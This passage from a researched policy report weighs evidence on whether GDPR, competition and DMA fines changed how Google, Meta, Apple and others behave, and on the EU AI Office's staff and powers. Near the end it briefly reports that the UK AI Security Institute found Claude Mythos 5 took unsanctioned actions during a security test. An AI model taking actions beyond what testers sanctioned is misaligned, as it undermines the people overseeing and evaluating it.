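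In November 2025 the High Court suspended the order until it had decided the appeal. In April 2026 the Supreme Court let the suspension stand but made such suspensions harder to get in future. Mondaq's *Raising The Bar* explains that a company must now show a strong case, and that even then unrecoverable compliance costs aren't enough to justify a suspension, because the court regards them as a cost of doing business in a regulated industry.

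In June the High Court upheld the findings that TikTok had breached privacy law, but set aside the order banning data transfers to China. It did so because the regulator had refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law and had not explained why TikTok's privacy measures did not justify a milder order (Mondaq's *Verify, Guarantee, Demonstrate*). TikTok can keep transferring the data until the regulator decides what to do (Stanciuc, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*, 2026). Stanciuc also wrote that the €530 million fine stood, but according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), the court upheld the regulator's right to fine TikTok and left the amount for a later judgment.

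Meta never had to comply with its largest order. In May 2023 the Irish regulator gave it five months to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, but in July the European Commission approved a new legal framework for such transfers.

### Meta's three legal grounds for the same advertising

The order on Meta's personalized advertising is a better test, because it took effect. The GDPR requires companies to have a legal ground for using personal data. On 25 May 2018, the day the law began to apply, Meta stopped relying on consent and claimed that personalized ads were part of the service it had promised users by contract. The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained the same day.

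The Irish regulator at first accepted Meta's argument about the contract. In a draft decision, it proposed to fine Facebook €28–36 million for not explaining clearly how it used data. Regulators in other countries objected, and the European Data Protection Board overruled the draft. On 31 December 2022 the Irish regulator fined Meta €390 million over Facebook and Instagram and gave it three months to find a lawful ground for using the data.

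Meta then switched its legal ground to legitimate interests. In July 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, that Meta could not in practice use this ground for personalized ads without consent. Meta kept using it. Ten days after the ruling, Norway's privacy regulator banned such ads on Facebook and Instagram in Norway for three months unless users had consented. In August the regulator began fining Meta 1 million kroner (about $100,000) a day for ignoring the ban, and in October the Board extended the ban to the rest of the European Economic Area. By then Meta had said it would ask for consent, and it began doing so in November.

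| Period | Meta's legal ground | What a user could do |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 to April 2023 | Contract | Accept the terms or leave |
| April to November 2023 | Legitimate interests | Fill in a form to object |
| November 2023 to November 2024 | Consent | Agree, or pay from €9.99 a month |
| From November 2024 | Consent | Agree, pay from €5.99 a month, or see less personalized ads for free |

Meta responded to the €390 million fine and the accompanying order by giving users an objection form. It did not offer a choice that most people would notice until after the court ruling and the Norwegian ban, five and a half years after the complaint. It is hard to say which of these mattered most. A new EU law on competition between digital platforms was also about to require consent, and pressure under that law led Meta to add the free option with less personalized ads.

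The decisions dealt with whether Meta could use its records of what people do on its services for advertising. None required it to stop recording that activity, and a user who clicks "agree" gets much the same ads as before. Meta's revenue from Europe grew in both 2023 and 2024. It might have grown faster without the consent screen, but the change clearly didn't ruin the advertising business that the complaint was about.

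### Did companies collect less data?

In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 popular websites used. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, and the law's effect lasted only among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

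Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz (2023) compared online travel sites in the EU with sites elsewhere, using data from a company that tracked their visitors. After the GDPR took effect, the company saw 12.5% fewer consumers at EU sites because people could now refuse tracking, but it could follow the remaining ones for longer. Many of those who refused had probably been deleting their cookies and reappearing as new visitors, so the 12.5% drop overstates the loss to advertisers.

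Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024) found the largest lasting effect in a study of a large cloud provider's customers. Two years after the GDPR took effect, EU companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable US companies.

These studies measure the effect of the law as a whole and can't isolate the effect of fines. Regulators hadn't yet issued any large GDPR fines in the first week, so the fall that week can't have been a response to them. Websites were presumably being careful until they knew how strict regulators would be. The rebound is consistent with websites relaxing when no fines came, although they may also have needed a few months to set up consent screens. The studies also provide little evidence about the data that Google and Meta collect on their own services. The first study suggests that the law initially strengthened both companies against smaller rivals.

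A French case gives clearer evidence about fines. In January 2022 the French privacy regulator fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because users could accept tracking cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. It gave the companies three months to fix this, with a penalty of €100,000 for each further day. Google announced a "reject all" button in April. The regulator acted under a separate law on cookies, so it didn't have to wait for Ireland's regulator. It also asked for a small change that anyone could check by opening the website, while few of the AI Act's safety duties are that easy to check.

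### Fines on OpenAI and Clearview AI

In December 2024 Italy's privacy regulator fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT. It found that OpenAI had trained the model on personal data without first identifying a legal ground, had told people too little about this, had not reported a data breach and had no system for checking users' ages. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in 2025 and reportedly annulled it in March 2026. OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's privacy settings in Italy before the fine, in response to the regulator's temporary block on the service in 2023.

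Clearview AI is an American company that copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet to build a search tool for the police. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had ignored an order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview appears to have paid none of these fines. It says it has no offices or customers in the EU and that the GDPR doesn't apply to it. European regulators have no easy way to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe.

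OpenAI, Anthropic and Google couldn't copy Clearview without giving up their European customers. But a lab that released a model's weights publicly and sold nothing in Europe would be in much the same position as Clearview.

One informal request achieved more than any of these fines. In 2024 Meta told the Irish regulator that it planned to train AI models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Linkomies (2025) notes in *Are data protection fines effective?* that Meta paused when the regulator asked it to. It started the training about a year later, after making some changes. A year is a long delay in AI, and the regulator had not found a breach. Meta may have been cautious because a model trained on unlawful data is expensive to fix, whereas a company can change the legal grounds for its advertising system in a few weeks.

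### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

The United States has shown that a privacy regulator can collect a very large penalty. In July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, for breaking a 2012 order under which it had promised not to mislead users about their privacy. Facebook had agreed to the penalty in a settlement, which a judge approved in April 2020, so there was no appeal.

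Facebook's shares rose by 1.8% on the day newspapers reported that the FTC had approved the penalty, which added about $10 billion to the company's market value, twice the penalty. Facebook had told investors in April to expect a penalty of up to $5 billion, so the share price already reflected most of the cost. The rise suggests that investors had feared something worse than a fine, such as limits on how Facebook could use data.

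The FTC's commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. The majority argued that the FTC was unlikely to win as much in court. Rohit Chopra objected that the settlement left Facebook's business model alone and let the company keep collecting as much data as it liked, provided it documented its decisions. He also criticized the settlement for shielding Facebook and its executives from claims over earlier conduct. Rebecca Slaughter thought the penalty was too small and that the FTC should have sued both Facebook and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

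The settlement imposed new duties on Facebook, which had to review the privacy risks of every new product, set up a privacy committee of independent directors and pay for outside assessments for 20 years. Zuckerberg had to certify personally that the company was complying, so he could face penalties for a false statement.

In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the 2020 order too. The outside assessor had found serious gaps in Meta's privacy programme, and the FTC said that Meta had misled parents about who could contact their children on its Messenger Kids app. The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. Meta denied the accusations and challenged the proceedings in court. Some of the alleged conduct took place before the 2020 order, so it is weak evidence of whether the penalty worked. The assessor's findings, which exist only because of the settlement,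 are stronger evidence.

### What the AI Act's central enforcement changes

The European Commission itself fines providers of general-purpose AI models, which avoids two of the GDPR's problems. Cases do not go through a lead authority in the company's home country that a board can overrule, so years of argument over who can be sued, as in WhatsApp's case, are much less likely. Payment is also more secure, because under the EU treaties a court challenge does not suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders it. Companies that appeal usually either pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee.

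The AI Office could still lose in the ways that the privacy regulators did. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent violations. The Amazon fine failed on that point, though the Commission knows about the requirement in advance. TikTok got an order set aside partly because the regulator had refused to read one expert opinion, and a company under investigation for its safety testing could submit dozens. Amazon won a suspension because the regulator's instructions were unclear. An order to reduce a systemic risk would also be unclear unless the AI Office specified which safeguards it wanted, which is difficult when researchers disagree about what works.

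A company could also respond as Meta did, by changing its justification and keeping the practice. Much of what the AI Act requires of model providers is written assessment, so a company that receives an order could improve its assessment without changing the model.

Central enforcement does not make investigations quick either. The Google case took six years and seven months from the opening of the investigation to the fine. At that pace, a case the Commission opened in December 2026 would end in July 2033.

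The privacy cases also suggest that fines will be far below the legal maximum. Meta's €1.2 billion fine, the largest under the GDPR so far, was about 1.1% of its 2022 revenue, when the maximum was 4%. Google's fine was about 0.12% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. Anthropic's estimated maximum fine for 2026 is $1.65 billion. If the Commission fined Anthropic the same share of the maximum as Meta, the fine would be about $450 million. At Google's share, it would be about $50 million. In the earlier example, Anthropic gained $340 million by skipping a month of safety tests. A $450 million fine would deter that only if the chance of punishment were above about 75%, and a $50 million fine would not deter it even if punishment were certain.

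## Did competition and platform fines change Google, Apple and Meta?

The European Commission opened its first competition case against Google in 2010, eight years before the GDPR took effect. Its fines have held up better than those of the privacy regulators. It has made Google, Apple and Meta redesign products, often just before daily penalties could begin, but the redesigns have done little to reduce the companies' market power.

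### Six fines on Google

The Commission has fined Google under two sets of rules. Competition law bans a dominant company from abusing its position, and the Commission has to prove each abuse. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) instead gives the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, a fixed list of duties, which Google has had to follow since March 2024. A first fine under either set of rules can reach 10% of worldwide annual turnover.

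The amounts and appeal results below come mainly from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026), The New Daily (2024), Society for Computers & Law's *General Court erred in finding Commission had not shown that Google's contract*, and Mint's *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine over search, play store breaches*. The percentages use turnover in the year before each decision, converted at that year's average exchange rate.

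| Case | Conduct | Opened | Decided | Fine | Share of turnover | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Ranking its own price-comparison service above rivals | November 2010 | June 2017 | €2.42 billion | 3.0% | Upheld, September 2024 |
| Android | Making phone makers pre-install Search and Chrome | April 2015 | July 2018 | €4.34 billion | 4.4% | Cut to €4.125 billion in 2022; upheld, July 2026 |
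| AdSense | Limiting rivals' search ads on other websites | July 2016 | March 2019 | €1.49 billion | 1.3% | Annulled, September 2024; Commission has appealed |
| Advertising technology | Favouring its own ad exchange | June 2021 | September 2025 | €2.95 billion | 0.9% | Google said it would appeal |
| Search (DMA) | Favouring its own services in search results | March 2024 | July 2026 | €460 million | 0.13% | Google said it might appeal |
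| Google Play (DMA) | Stopping app developers from steering users to cheaper offers | March 2024 | July 2026 | €430 million | 0.12% | Google said it might appeal |

The five EU fines against Google that still stand total about €10.38 billion, the figure given in a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine*. CNA's *Setback for Google as EU Court adviser backs $1.7 billion antitrust fine* includes the annulled AdSense fine in that total, but adding it would bring the sum to about €11.9 billion. Only the Shopping and Android fines, €6.55 billion together, have survived every appeal. The €10.38 billion equals eight to nine days of Alphabet's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

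Shopping took 13 years and nine months from the opening of the case to the final judgment, and Android took 11 years and two months, an average of about twelve and a half years. That average is weak because it rests on only two cases, but AdSense won't lower the average, since it is already more than ten years old and the Court of Justice won't rule on it until 2027. Juliane Kokott, the court's adviser on the case, recommended in November 2026 that the judges send it back to the lower court to be reconsidered, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-826/24 P, Commission v Google*.

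Google gains less from delay in Commission cases than in Irish ones, because an appeal doesn't normally suspend the Commission's fines or orders. Under the July 2026 decision on Search, Google also owes interest on any late payment at the European Central Bank's main rate plus 3.5 percentage points.

As Alphabet has grown, the fines have shrunk as a share of its turnover. The Commission doesn't start from total turnover when it calculates competition fines. It based the Shopping fine on the revenue of Google's comparison service in 13 European countries. In the July 2026 decision on Search, the legal maximum was about €35.6 billion, according to PPC Land, and the Commission imposed about 1.3% of that, partly because the law was new.

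### Google Shopping and the second fine for self-preferencing in search

Self-preferencing means a platform favours its own services over those of rivals that depend on it. In 2017, the European Commission gave Google 90 days to treat rival price-comparison services the same way as its own. Google responded that September by auctioning places in its box of shopping ads. It ran its own comparison service, Google Shopping, as a separate unit that had to bid against rivals.

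Rival comparison sites got into Google's shopping box, but few shoppers reached their websites. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said in November 2019 that merchants were getting more clicks but competing comparison sites still got little traffic. A 2020 study that rivals commissioned from the consultancy Lademann put the share of the box's traffic that reached their sites at under 1%.

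PPC Land's account of the 2026 decision helps to explain why. Only comparison services can bid for ad places, so a shop that wants to advertise must pay one to place its ads. But almost all the ads link straight to the shop, and the Commission called the fraction of places filled by ads linking to a comparison site insignificant. The rivals had become middlemen for Google's advertising business, which brought some of them money but gave shoppers little reason to visit their sites.

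The Commission monitored the auction for years without fining Google for breaking the 2017 order. PPC Land reports that a court in Stockholm found that the abuse had never stopped and awarded damages to a private claimant, Klarna, which owns the comparison site PriceRunner. It puts Google's loss at £950 million, more than the two DMA fines combined.

The second fine for self-preferencing in search covers much more of the results page. In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the European Commission objected to Google favoring its flight, train, hotel, map, translation, sports and games services as well as its shopping service. Under the DMA, the Commission had to show only that similar outside services existed and that Google gave its own more prominence, not that Google had harmed competition. The case still took 28 months, against a 12-month benchmark in the law.

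Google had made some changes by the time the duties began in March 2024. For example, it removed its Google Flights unit from the results page (Kirkwood, 2026, *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine*). In March 2025, the Commission told Google that these changes weren't enough and suggested that it either give rivals the same prominence or remove its own special features. A year later, Google reported that it had made no further changes. The Commission concluded that Google "could not have been unaware" it was breaking the law.

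The Commission treated Google as a first offender, though, because the 2017 fine came under a different law. The next similar breach of the DMA could raise the maximum fine to 20% of turnover, or about €71 billion on 2025 figures.

The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply. After that, it would need a further decision to impose periodic penalties, which could reach 5% of average daily worldwide turnover, or about €49 million a day for Alphabet. At that rate, Google would owe more than the original €460 million after ten days.

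On 8 September, about two weeks before the deadline, Google introduced a new results page across Europe. *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a page with one specialized search service at the top, two more below it with less detail, and then a row of hotels, airlines or restaurants without features such as live prices. A search for Paris hotels might now begin with offers from Booking.com, and clicking on one takes the user to that site. Google's algorithm still chooses which service comes first.

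Google called this the largest drop in quality in its search engine's history. TecnoAndroid's *Google Search cambia in UE* reports that Google also said earlier changes under the DMA had cut free direct traffic to European businesses in the booking sector by 30%. Stanciuc points out that all the figures come from Google, so outsiders can't check them. Google has an obvious reason to make the order look foolish. But trade associations for shops, hotels and airlines have also complained that such changes make their members depend more on booking and comparison sites. A remedy that helps Google's rivals may not help the businesses or customers who use those rivals.

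By October the Commission had not decided whether the new page was enough, according to SMARTmania's *Google tvrdí, že kvůli požadavkům Bruselu musí z hledání odstranit ceny hotelů*. It was also still discussing how to apply the ruling to Google's AI-generated answers, which could replace much of the page that rivals have fought over for 16 years.

### Choice screens on Android

The Android fine, the largest of the six, was for restrictions Google placed on phone manufacturers. Google required them to install its search app and Chrome browser if they wanted the Play Store, which few phones could sell without. It also stopped them from selling phones with versions of Android it hadn't approved.

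After the 2018 decision, Google let manufacturers in Europe license the Play Store separately, for a fee, and sell phones running unapproved versions of Android. From March 2020, it also showed people setting up a new Android phone a choice of search engines. At first, rivals had to bid for places. They complained that the auction favoured whoever earned the most from each user, and in September 2021 Google made the places free and added more.

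Google's share of searches in Europe hardly changed. Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo compared countries where regulators had intervened with countries where they had not, and estimated that the European measures reduced Google's share by less than one percentage point. A similar intervention in Russia had a much larger effect, probably because Yandex was already a strong and familiar rival there.

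An experiment by Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) helps explain the difference. When they made Google users on desktop computers choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only about one percentage point. When they paid users to try Bing for two weeks, about a third wanted to keep it. When they changed the default to Bing, many people left it there. Changing the default therefore did much more for Bing than offering a choice to people who hadn't tried it.

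This fits the EU courts' finding in the Android case that users tend to stay with apps already on their phones. Google says it changed its agreements to comply with the decision, The Free Press Journal reported, and it seems to have done so. But Google had been the default on phones for years before the order, and by then most Europeans were used to it.

### Apple, Meta and the threat of daily penalties

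In April 2025, the Commission imposed its first DMA fines, €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta. They came to about 0.14% and 0.13% of the companies' 2024 turnover, nearly the same share as each of Google's fines a year later. The three companies did very different things and earned very different amounts from them, so it seems very unlikely that the fines were set mainly to remove the gain.

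Apple had restricted how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store, and the Commission gave it 60 days to stop. In June 2025, as the deadline arrived, Apple let developers in the EU link to outside offers more freely, but it kept charging commission on many of the resulting sales. When Apple appealed the penalty the next month, a spokesperson said "We implemented this to avoid punitive daily fines", according to The Verge's *Apple appeals its $580 million EU penalty*. Those fines could have reached about €50 million a day.

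Apple's statement is unusually direct evidence of a company's motive. But Apple also had an interest in saying this, because a company suing to overturn an order won't want to call its compliance voluntary.

The Commission fined Meta for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between agreeing to personalized ads and paying. The fine covered only March to November 2024, because in November Meta added a free option with ads that were less personalized. Meta made this change after the Commission's preliminary findings but five months before the fine. The Commission doubted that the new option was good enough and warned Meta in June 2025 that daily penalties could follow. In December, the Commission announced that Meta would give users a clearer choice from January 2026.

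Google changed its Play Store terms before its fine too. New fees took effect worldwide on 30 June 2026, three weeks before the decision, and developers could direct customers elsewhere if they paid 10% on subscriptions. The Commission called this good progress. But European pressure doesn't fully explain the change, because the games company Epic had also sued Google in the United States over similar rules, won before a jury and later settled.

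### Microsoft's daily fines

The Commission has only threatened Google, Apple and Meta with daily penalties in these cases. It actually imposed them on Microsoft in the 2000s.

In March 2004, the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to give rivals the technical information they needed to make server software that worked well with Windows. Microsoft also had to offer a version of Windows without its media player. It priced that version about the same as the full one, and almost nobody bought it.

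Microsoft took much longer to provide the technical information. In July 2006, the Commission fined it €280.5 million for 187 days of delay, or €1.5 million a day. Microsoft then delivered usable documents but charged prices that the Commission thought unreasonable. In 2008, the Commission fined it a further €899 million for this, covering 488 days at about €1.8 million a day. A court later cut the fine to €860 million.

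Microsoft complied in October 2007, three and a half years after the order. It cut its royalty for worldwide patent rights from 5.95% of rivals' sales to 0.4% and offered the rest of the information for a single payment of €10,000. Two months later, developers of Samba, a free program that competes with Microsoft's server software, accepted the offer. Microsoft did not comply while the daily penalty grew, but did so five weeks after losing its main court challenge, which suggests it was waiting to see whether the court would uphold the order.

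The penalties may have been too small to hurry Microsoft. Each was below 2% of its daily revenue at the time, though the law allowed up to 5%. The limit for AI products is based on the previous year's turnover, so for a fast-growing company it could be an even smaller share of current revenue. If the AI Office imposed a daily penalty on Anthropic in December 2026 and used its 2025 turnover, the maximum would be about $630,000, or 0.3% of the company's daily revenue in the third quarter. By January 2027, when the AI Office could use 2026 turnover, the maximum would be about $7.5 million, or 4% of that daily revenue.

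In Microsoft's later browser case, the company promised in 2009 to show European Windows users a choice of browsers, and the Commission closed the case without a fine. From May 2011 to July 2012, a faulty update left the choice screen off about 15 million computers. Microsoft was responsible for reporting on its own compliance, and the Commission didn't notice the problem until others complained. It fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013. If the Commission could overlook a screen missing from millions of computers, it could easily overlook a broken promise about tests inside an AI company's laboratory.

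### X and AliExpress

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. It found that X misled users by selling the blue tick that had once marked verified accounts. It also found that X kept a poor public record of its advertisements and obstructed researchers who wanted data.

X's owner, Elon Musk, attacked the decision, and within days X closed the Commission's advertising account, accusing it of misusing the service. In February 2026, X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court. By then, the Commission had opened a separate case over X's chatbot, Grok.

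AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, was more cooperative but received a larger fine under the same law. In June 2025, the Commission accepted binding promises from AliExpress on matters such as checking its traders and handling complaints. It continued to investigate how well the company kept illegal products off its site, and in July 2026 fined it €550 million, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*. AliExpress had already changed its systems a year earlier because of the promises, without a fine. It is harder to check whether the fine will make it remove more illegal products, because the Commission would need to know how many there were before and how many its inspectors miss.

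X and AliExpress differ in ownership, politics and the kind of duty they broke, so comparing their fines can't show what size of fine works better. But X's case suggests that a company may react badly to a small fine if its owner thinks a public fight is worthwhile.

### Why US judges refused to break up Google

In the United States, the Justice Department and groups of states won two monopoly cases against Google, over search in 2024 and advertising technology in 2025. Neither led to a fine. In both cases, the government asked the court to order changes to Google's business, including the sale of part of it.

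In his September 2025 remedies decision in the search case, Judge Amit Mehta banned Google from making exclusive deals to be the default search engine and limited its default contracts to one year. Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors and let them use its results for a time. In the first year, they can use Google's results for up to 40% of their queries (Sharma, 2026, *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*).

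Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome because the Justice Department had not shown a strong enough causal link between owning Chrome and the illegal monopoly, or that milder remedies would fail. He also thought separating Chrome from Google would be messy and risky for users.

Mehta let Google keep paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. Sharma thinks this makes the limits on contracts largely useless, since Mehta accepted that no rival could outbid Google. The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but by May Google had not yet been required to share any data, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). A technical committee still had to settle the licence terms and privacy safeguards.

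Both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google wants to overturn the ruling or, failing that, avoid sharing its data with AI companies such as OpenAI. The states want the court to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. Without a ban, they argue, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

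In the advertising case, Google had illegally tied its ad exchange, AdX, to the software that websites use to sell advertising space. In September 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to make Google sell AdX. Like Mehta, she applied the test from the Microsoft case, in which an appeals court in 2001 overturned an order to split Microsoft in two. Under that test, the government has to show a significant causal connection between the illegal conduct and the monopoly before a court will break up a company. Brinkema found that lawful advantages, such as demand from Google's search advertisers and years of investment, had contributed a great deal to Google's monopoly.

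National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* also describes practical objections to selling AdX. The government had no suitable buyer. AdX depends on Google systems with more than 100 million lines of code, and other software migrations of that size have taken five to eight years. Google could make the changes Brinkema ordered within 15 months.

Google has to end the tie, let rival software receive live bids from AdX and stop using several auction rules that favoured its own exchange. The government's own expert thought ending one of those rules would cut AdX's fee from 20% to about 16.6%. A monitor will have access to Google's documents, employees and source code for six years. This is more access than the AI Office could get from an ordinary information request, and it makes oversight depend much less on Google reporting its own mistakes.

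*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) argues that the two US rulings together change very little for Google's monopolies. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the Commission fined Google over similar practices in 2025, it said that only selling part of the business, rather than rules on conduct, seemed likely to end Google's conflict of interest. Brinkema replied to this sort of argument that distrust of Google can't justify a breakup by itself. She expects Google to obey because it would otherwise risk punishment for contempt of court and more private lawsuits.

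Google's record in the Shopping case gives reason to doubt her view, though it may prove right. Google followed the 2017 order closely enough to avoid a daily penalty, yet its rivals still got few visitors.

### Are the fines just a cost of doing business?

Critics say Google treats fines as an expense, citing six in nine years, three of them for self-preferencing. Johannes Reck, head of the travel company GetYourGuide, responded to the July 2026 decisions by asking for "recurring fines that make compliance the better deal". Alphabet's revenue from 2017 to 2025 was about $2.2 trillion, and all the fines that still stand total roughly half a percent of that, which supports his argument.

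However, the number of fines makes Google look more like a repeat offender than it was. Google began the conduct in the Shopping, Android, AdSense and advertising technology cases before the Commission first fined it in 2017, and had already dropped or changed the disputed AdSense clauses by then. The later fines mostly punished old practices that took years to investigate, so they can't show that Google ignored the first fine and started new abuses. The critics' best evidence is self-preferencing in search, because Google kept favouring other services of its own after losing the 2017 case.

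Defenders of the Commission look at when companies changed their products.

| Product | Fine | Main change | Timing of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdSense contracts | March 2019 | September 2016 | Two months after formal proceedings began |
| Google's shopping ads | June 2017 | September 2017 | At the 90-day deadline |
| Android licences | July 2018 | October 2018 | At the 90-day deadline |
| Meta's ads | April 2025 | November 2024, January 2026 | After preliminary findings; after a warning of daily penalties |
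| Apple's App Store | April 2025 | June 2025 | At the 60-day deadline |
| Google Play | July 2026 | June 2026 | Three weeks before the fine |
| Google Search | July 2026 | September 2026 | About two weeks before the 60-day deadline |

The dates are strong evidence that enforcement had some effect. They also suggest that the threat of more penalties mattered more than the fine already imposed. Google owed €460 million for its past conduct whether or not it redesigned its results page, so that fine gave it no financial reason to make the change. The redesign could, however, save it up to €49 million a day in further penalties.

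The evidence can't fully separate the effect of fines from the effect of orders, because the Commission usually announces both in the same decision. A fine may also make the threat of a larger one more believable. Google changed its AdSense contracts long before it was fined, but it knew a fine was possible, so the case doesn't show that fines are unnecessary. No case allows a clean comparison with a similar company that received an order and had no reason to fear a penalty.

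Google's shopping auction and choice screen were real changes to its products, but they left its market position nearly intact, partly because Google designed them. A company under an order will look for the smallest change the regulator might accept, and it usually knows the product better than the regulator does. The remedy can also come too late, after rivals have closed and users have formed habits.

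Deadlines work when officials can name a specific change and see whether the company has made it. An AI regulator might meet that standard by ordering a company to give outside testers access to a model before release. If it instead ordered the company to reduce the risk that a model escapes its test environment, the company would choose the safeguards, much as Google chose the auction, and the regulator would need its own tests to know whether the risk had fallen. It also could not impose daily penalties if the order concerned a general-purpose model.

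## Do regulators have the staff, money and access to find violations?

The European Commission's AI Office has enough staff to examine a few frontier AI companies closely. The AI Act lets it see almost anything it asks for about a model, but it has to know what to ask for. Most of the serious failures of 2026 became public because the companies disclosed them, and US state regulators depend on company reports even more than the AI Office does.

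### The AI Office's staff and pay

In late July 2026, the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, according to a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Of these, 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* (tportal), citing Politico, gives a similar count of 37 for the safety team. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Virkkunen told the European Parliament the safety team had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds.

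The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. Soares reports that this expansion depends on the EU's 2027 budget, though Fortune (2026) described it as already under way. In November 2025 the plan was to hire 53 people (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*), and the Commission may have filled some of those posts since.

The office has grown quickly from a small base. Around the end of 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff, only 30 of them working on the AI Act, and called for more than 200. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The compliance and safety teams together now have 72 people, some of whom deal with other parts of the Act.

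Both targets are guesses, because nobody had experienced the workload before the Commission first used its powers in August 2026. The AI Office sent its first questions about safety to about 10 companies, so its safety team has roughly four people for each. The office also has to supervise ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as products.

The EU AI Office struggles to hire partly because of pay. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found job postings with lightly taxed salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. The office can hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities. Its hiring procedures take months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. It has still attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute, so some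 people will accept a large pay cut to do this work. But at least two of its staff left for the UK institute in 2025.

The safety team had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving EU official who has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety, according to tportal. His years as an official partly make up for this. Privacy regulators lost cases against Amazon and TikTok because they made procedural mistakes, which an experienced official may be better at avoiding than an AI researcher. The team also needs AI researchers, who are harder to find than experienced officials.

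### Other regulators, and the companies they face

| Body | Staff | Money | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 145 (July 2026) | €46.5 million | Can demand documents and access to models |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250, of whom 90 technical (August 2025) | £100 million to start | Tests models if companies agree |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Small team in the federal standards agency | Up to $10 million earmarked for 2026 | Tests models if companies agree |
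| California Office of Emergency Services | General emergency agency | State budget | Receives incident reports and risk summaries |
| New York Department of Financial Services | New AI office, from 2027 | Fees on large frontier developers | Receives incident reports and disclosure statements |
| US Federal Trade Commission | About 1,200, for most of the economy | About $400 million a year | Can demand documents and testimony |
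| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | About 250 (2024) | Just under €30 million a year | Investigates misuse of personal data |

The UK institute has more than twice as many technical staff as the AI Office has people in its safety team. Transformer attributes this to the institute paying more, being free from much of the civil service's bureaucracy and being willing to hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. But the institute is not a regulator, and a company can refuse to let it test a model. It has still found problems. In 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions during one of the institute's security tests.

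California's Office of Emergency Services mostly prepares for wildfires and earthquakes. It can collect reports from AI companies, but SB 53 gives it no power to visit the companies and check what they report. New York sends its reports to the Department of Financial Services, which is better suited to the work because it already examines banks and insurers and charges them for the examinations.

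Among the companies being regulated, Alphabet had about 190,000 employees at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic each have several thousand. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on US federal lobbying in 2025. The whole digital industry spends about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, according to the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. That is more than three times the AI Office's budget of €46.5 million. The companies don't usually publish their legal costs, but Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, about 27 times the AI Office's budget.

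These comparisons exaggerate the problem somewhat. Checking work takes far fewer people than doing it, and most of Alphabet's employees don't work on frontier models. The pay gap seems more serious to me than the gap in staff numbers, which would matter less if a regulator could hire anyone it wanted.

### What an inspector would need to see

Suppose a company must test whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. The company describes the tests in a published report and says the model passed. An inspector would need four kinds of evidence to find out whether the company ran the tests properly.

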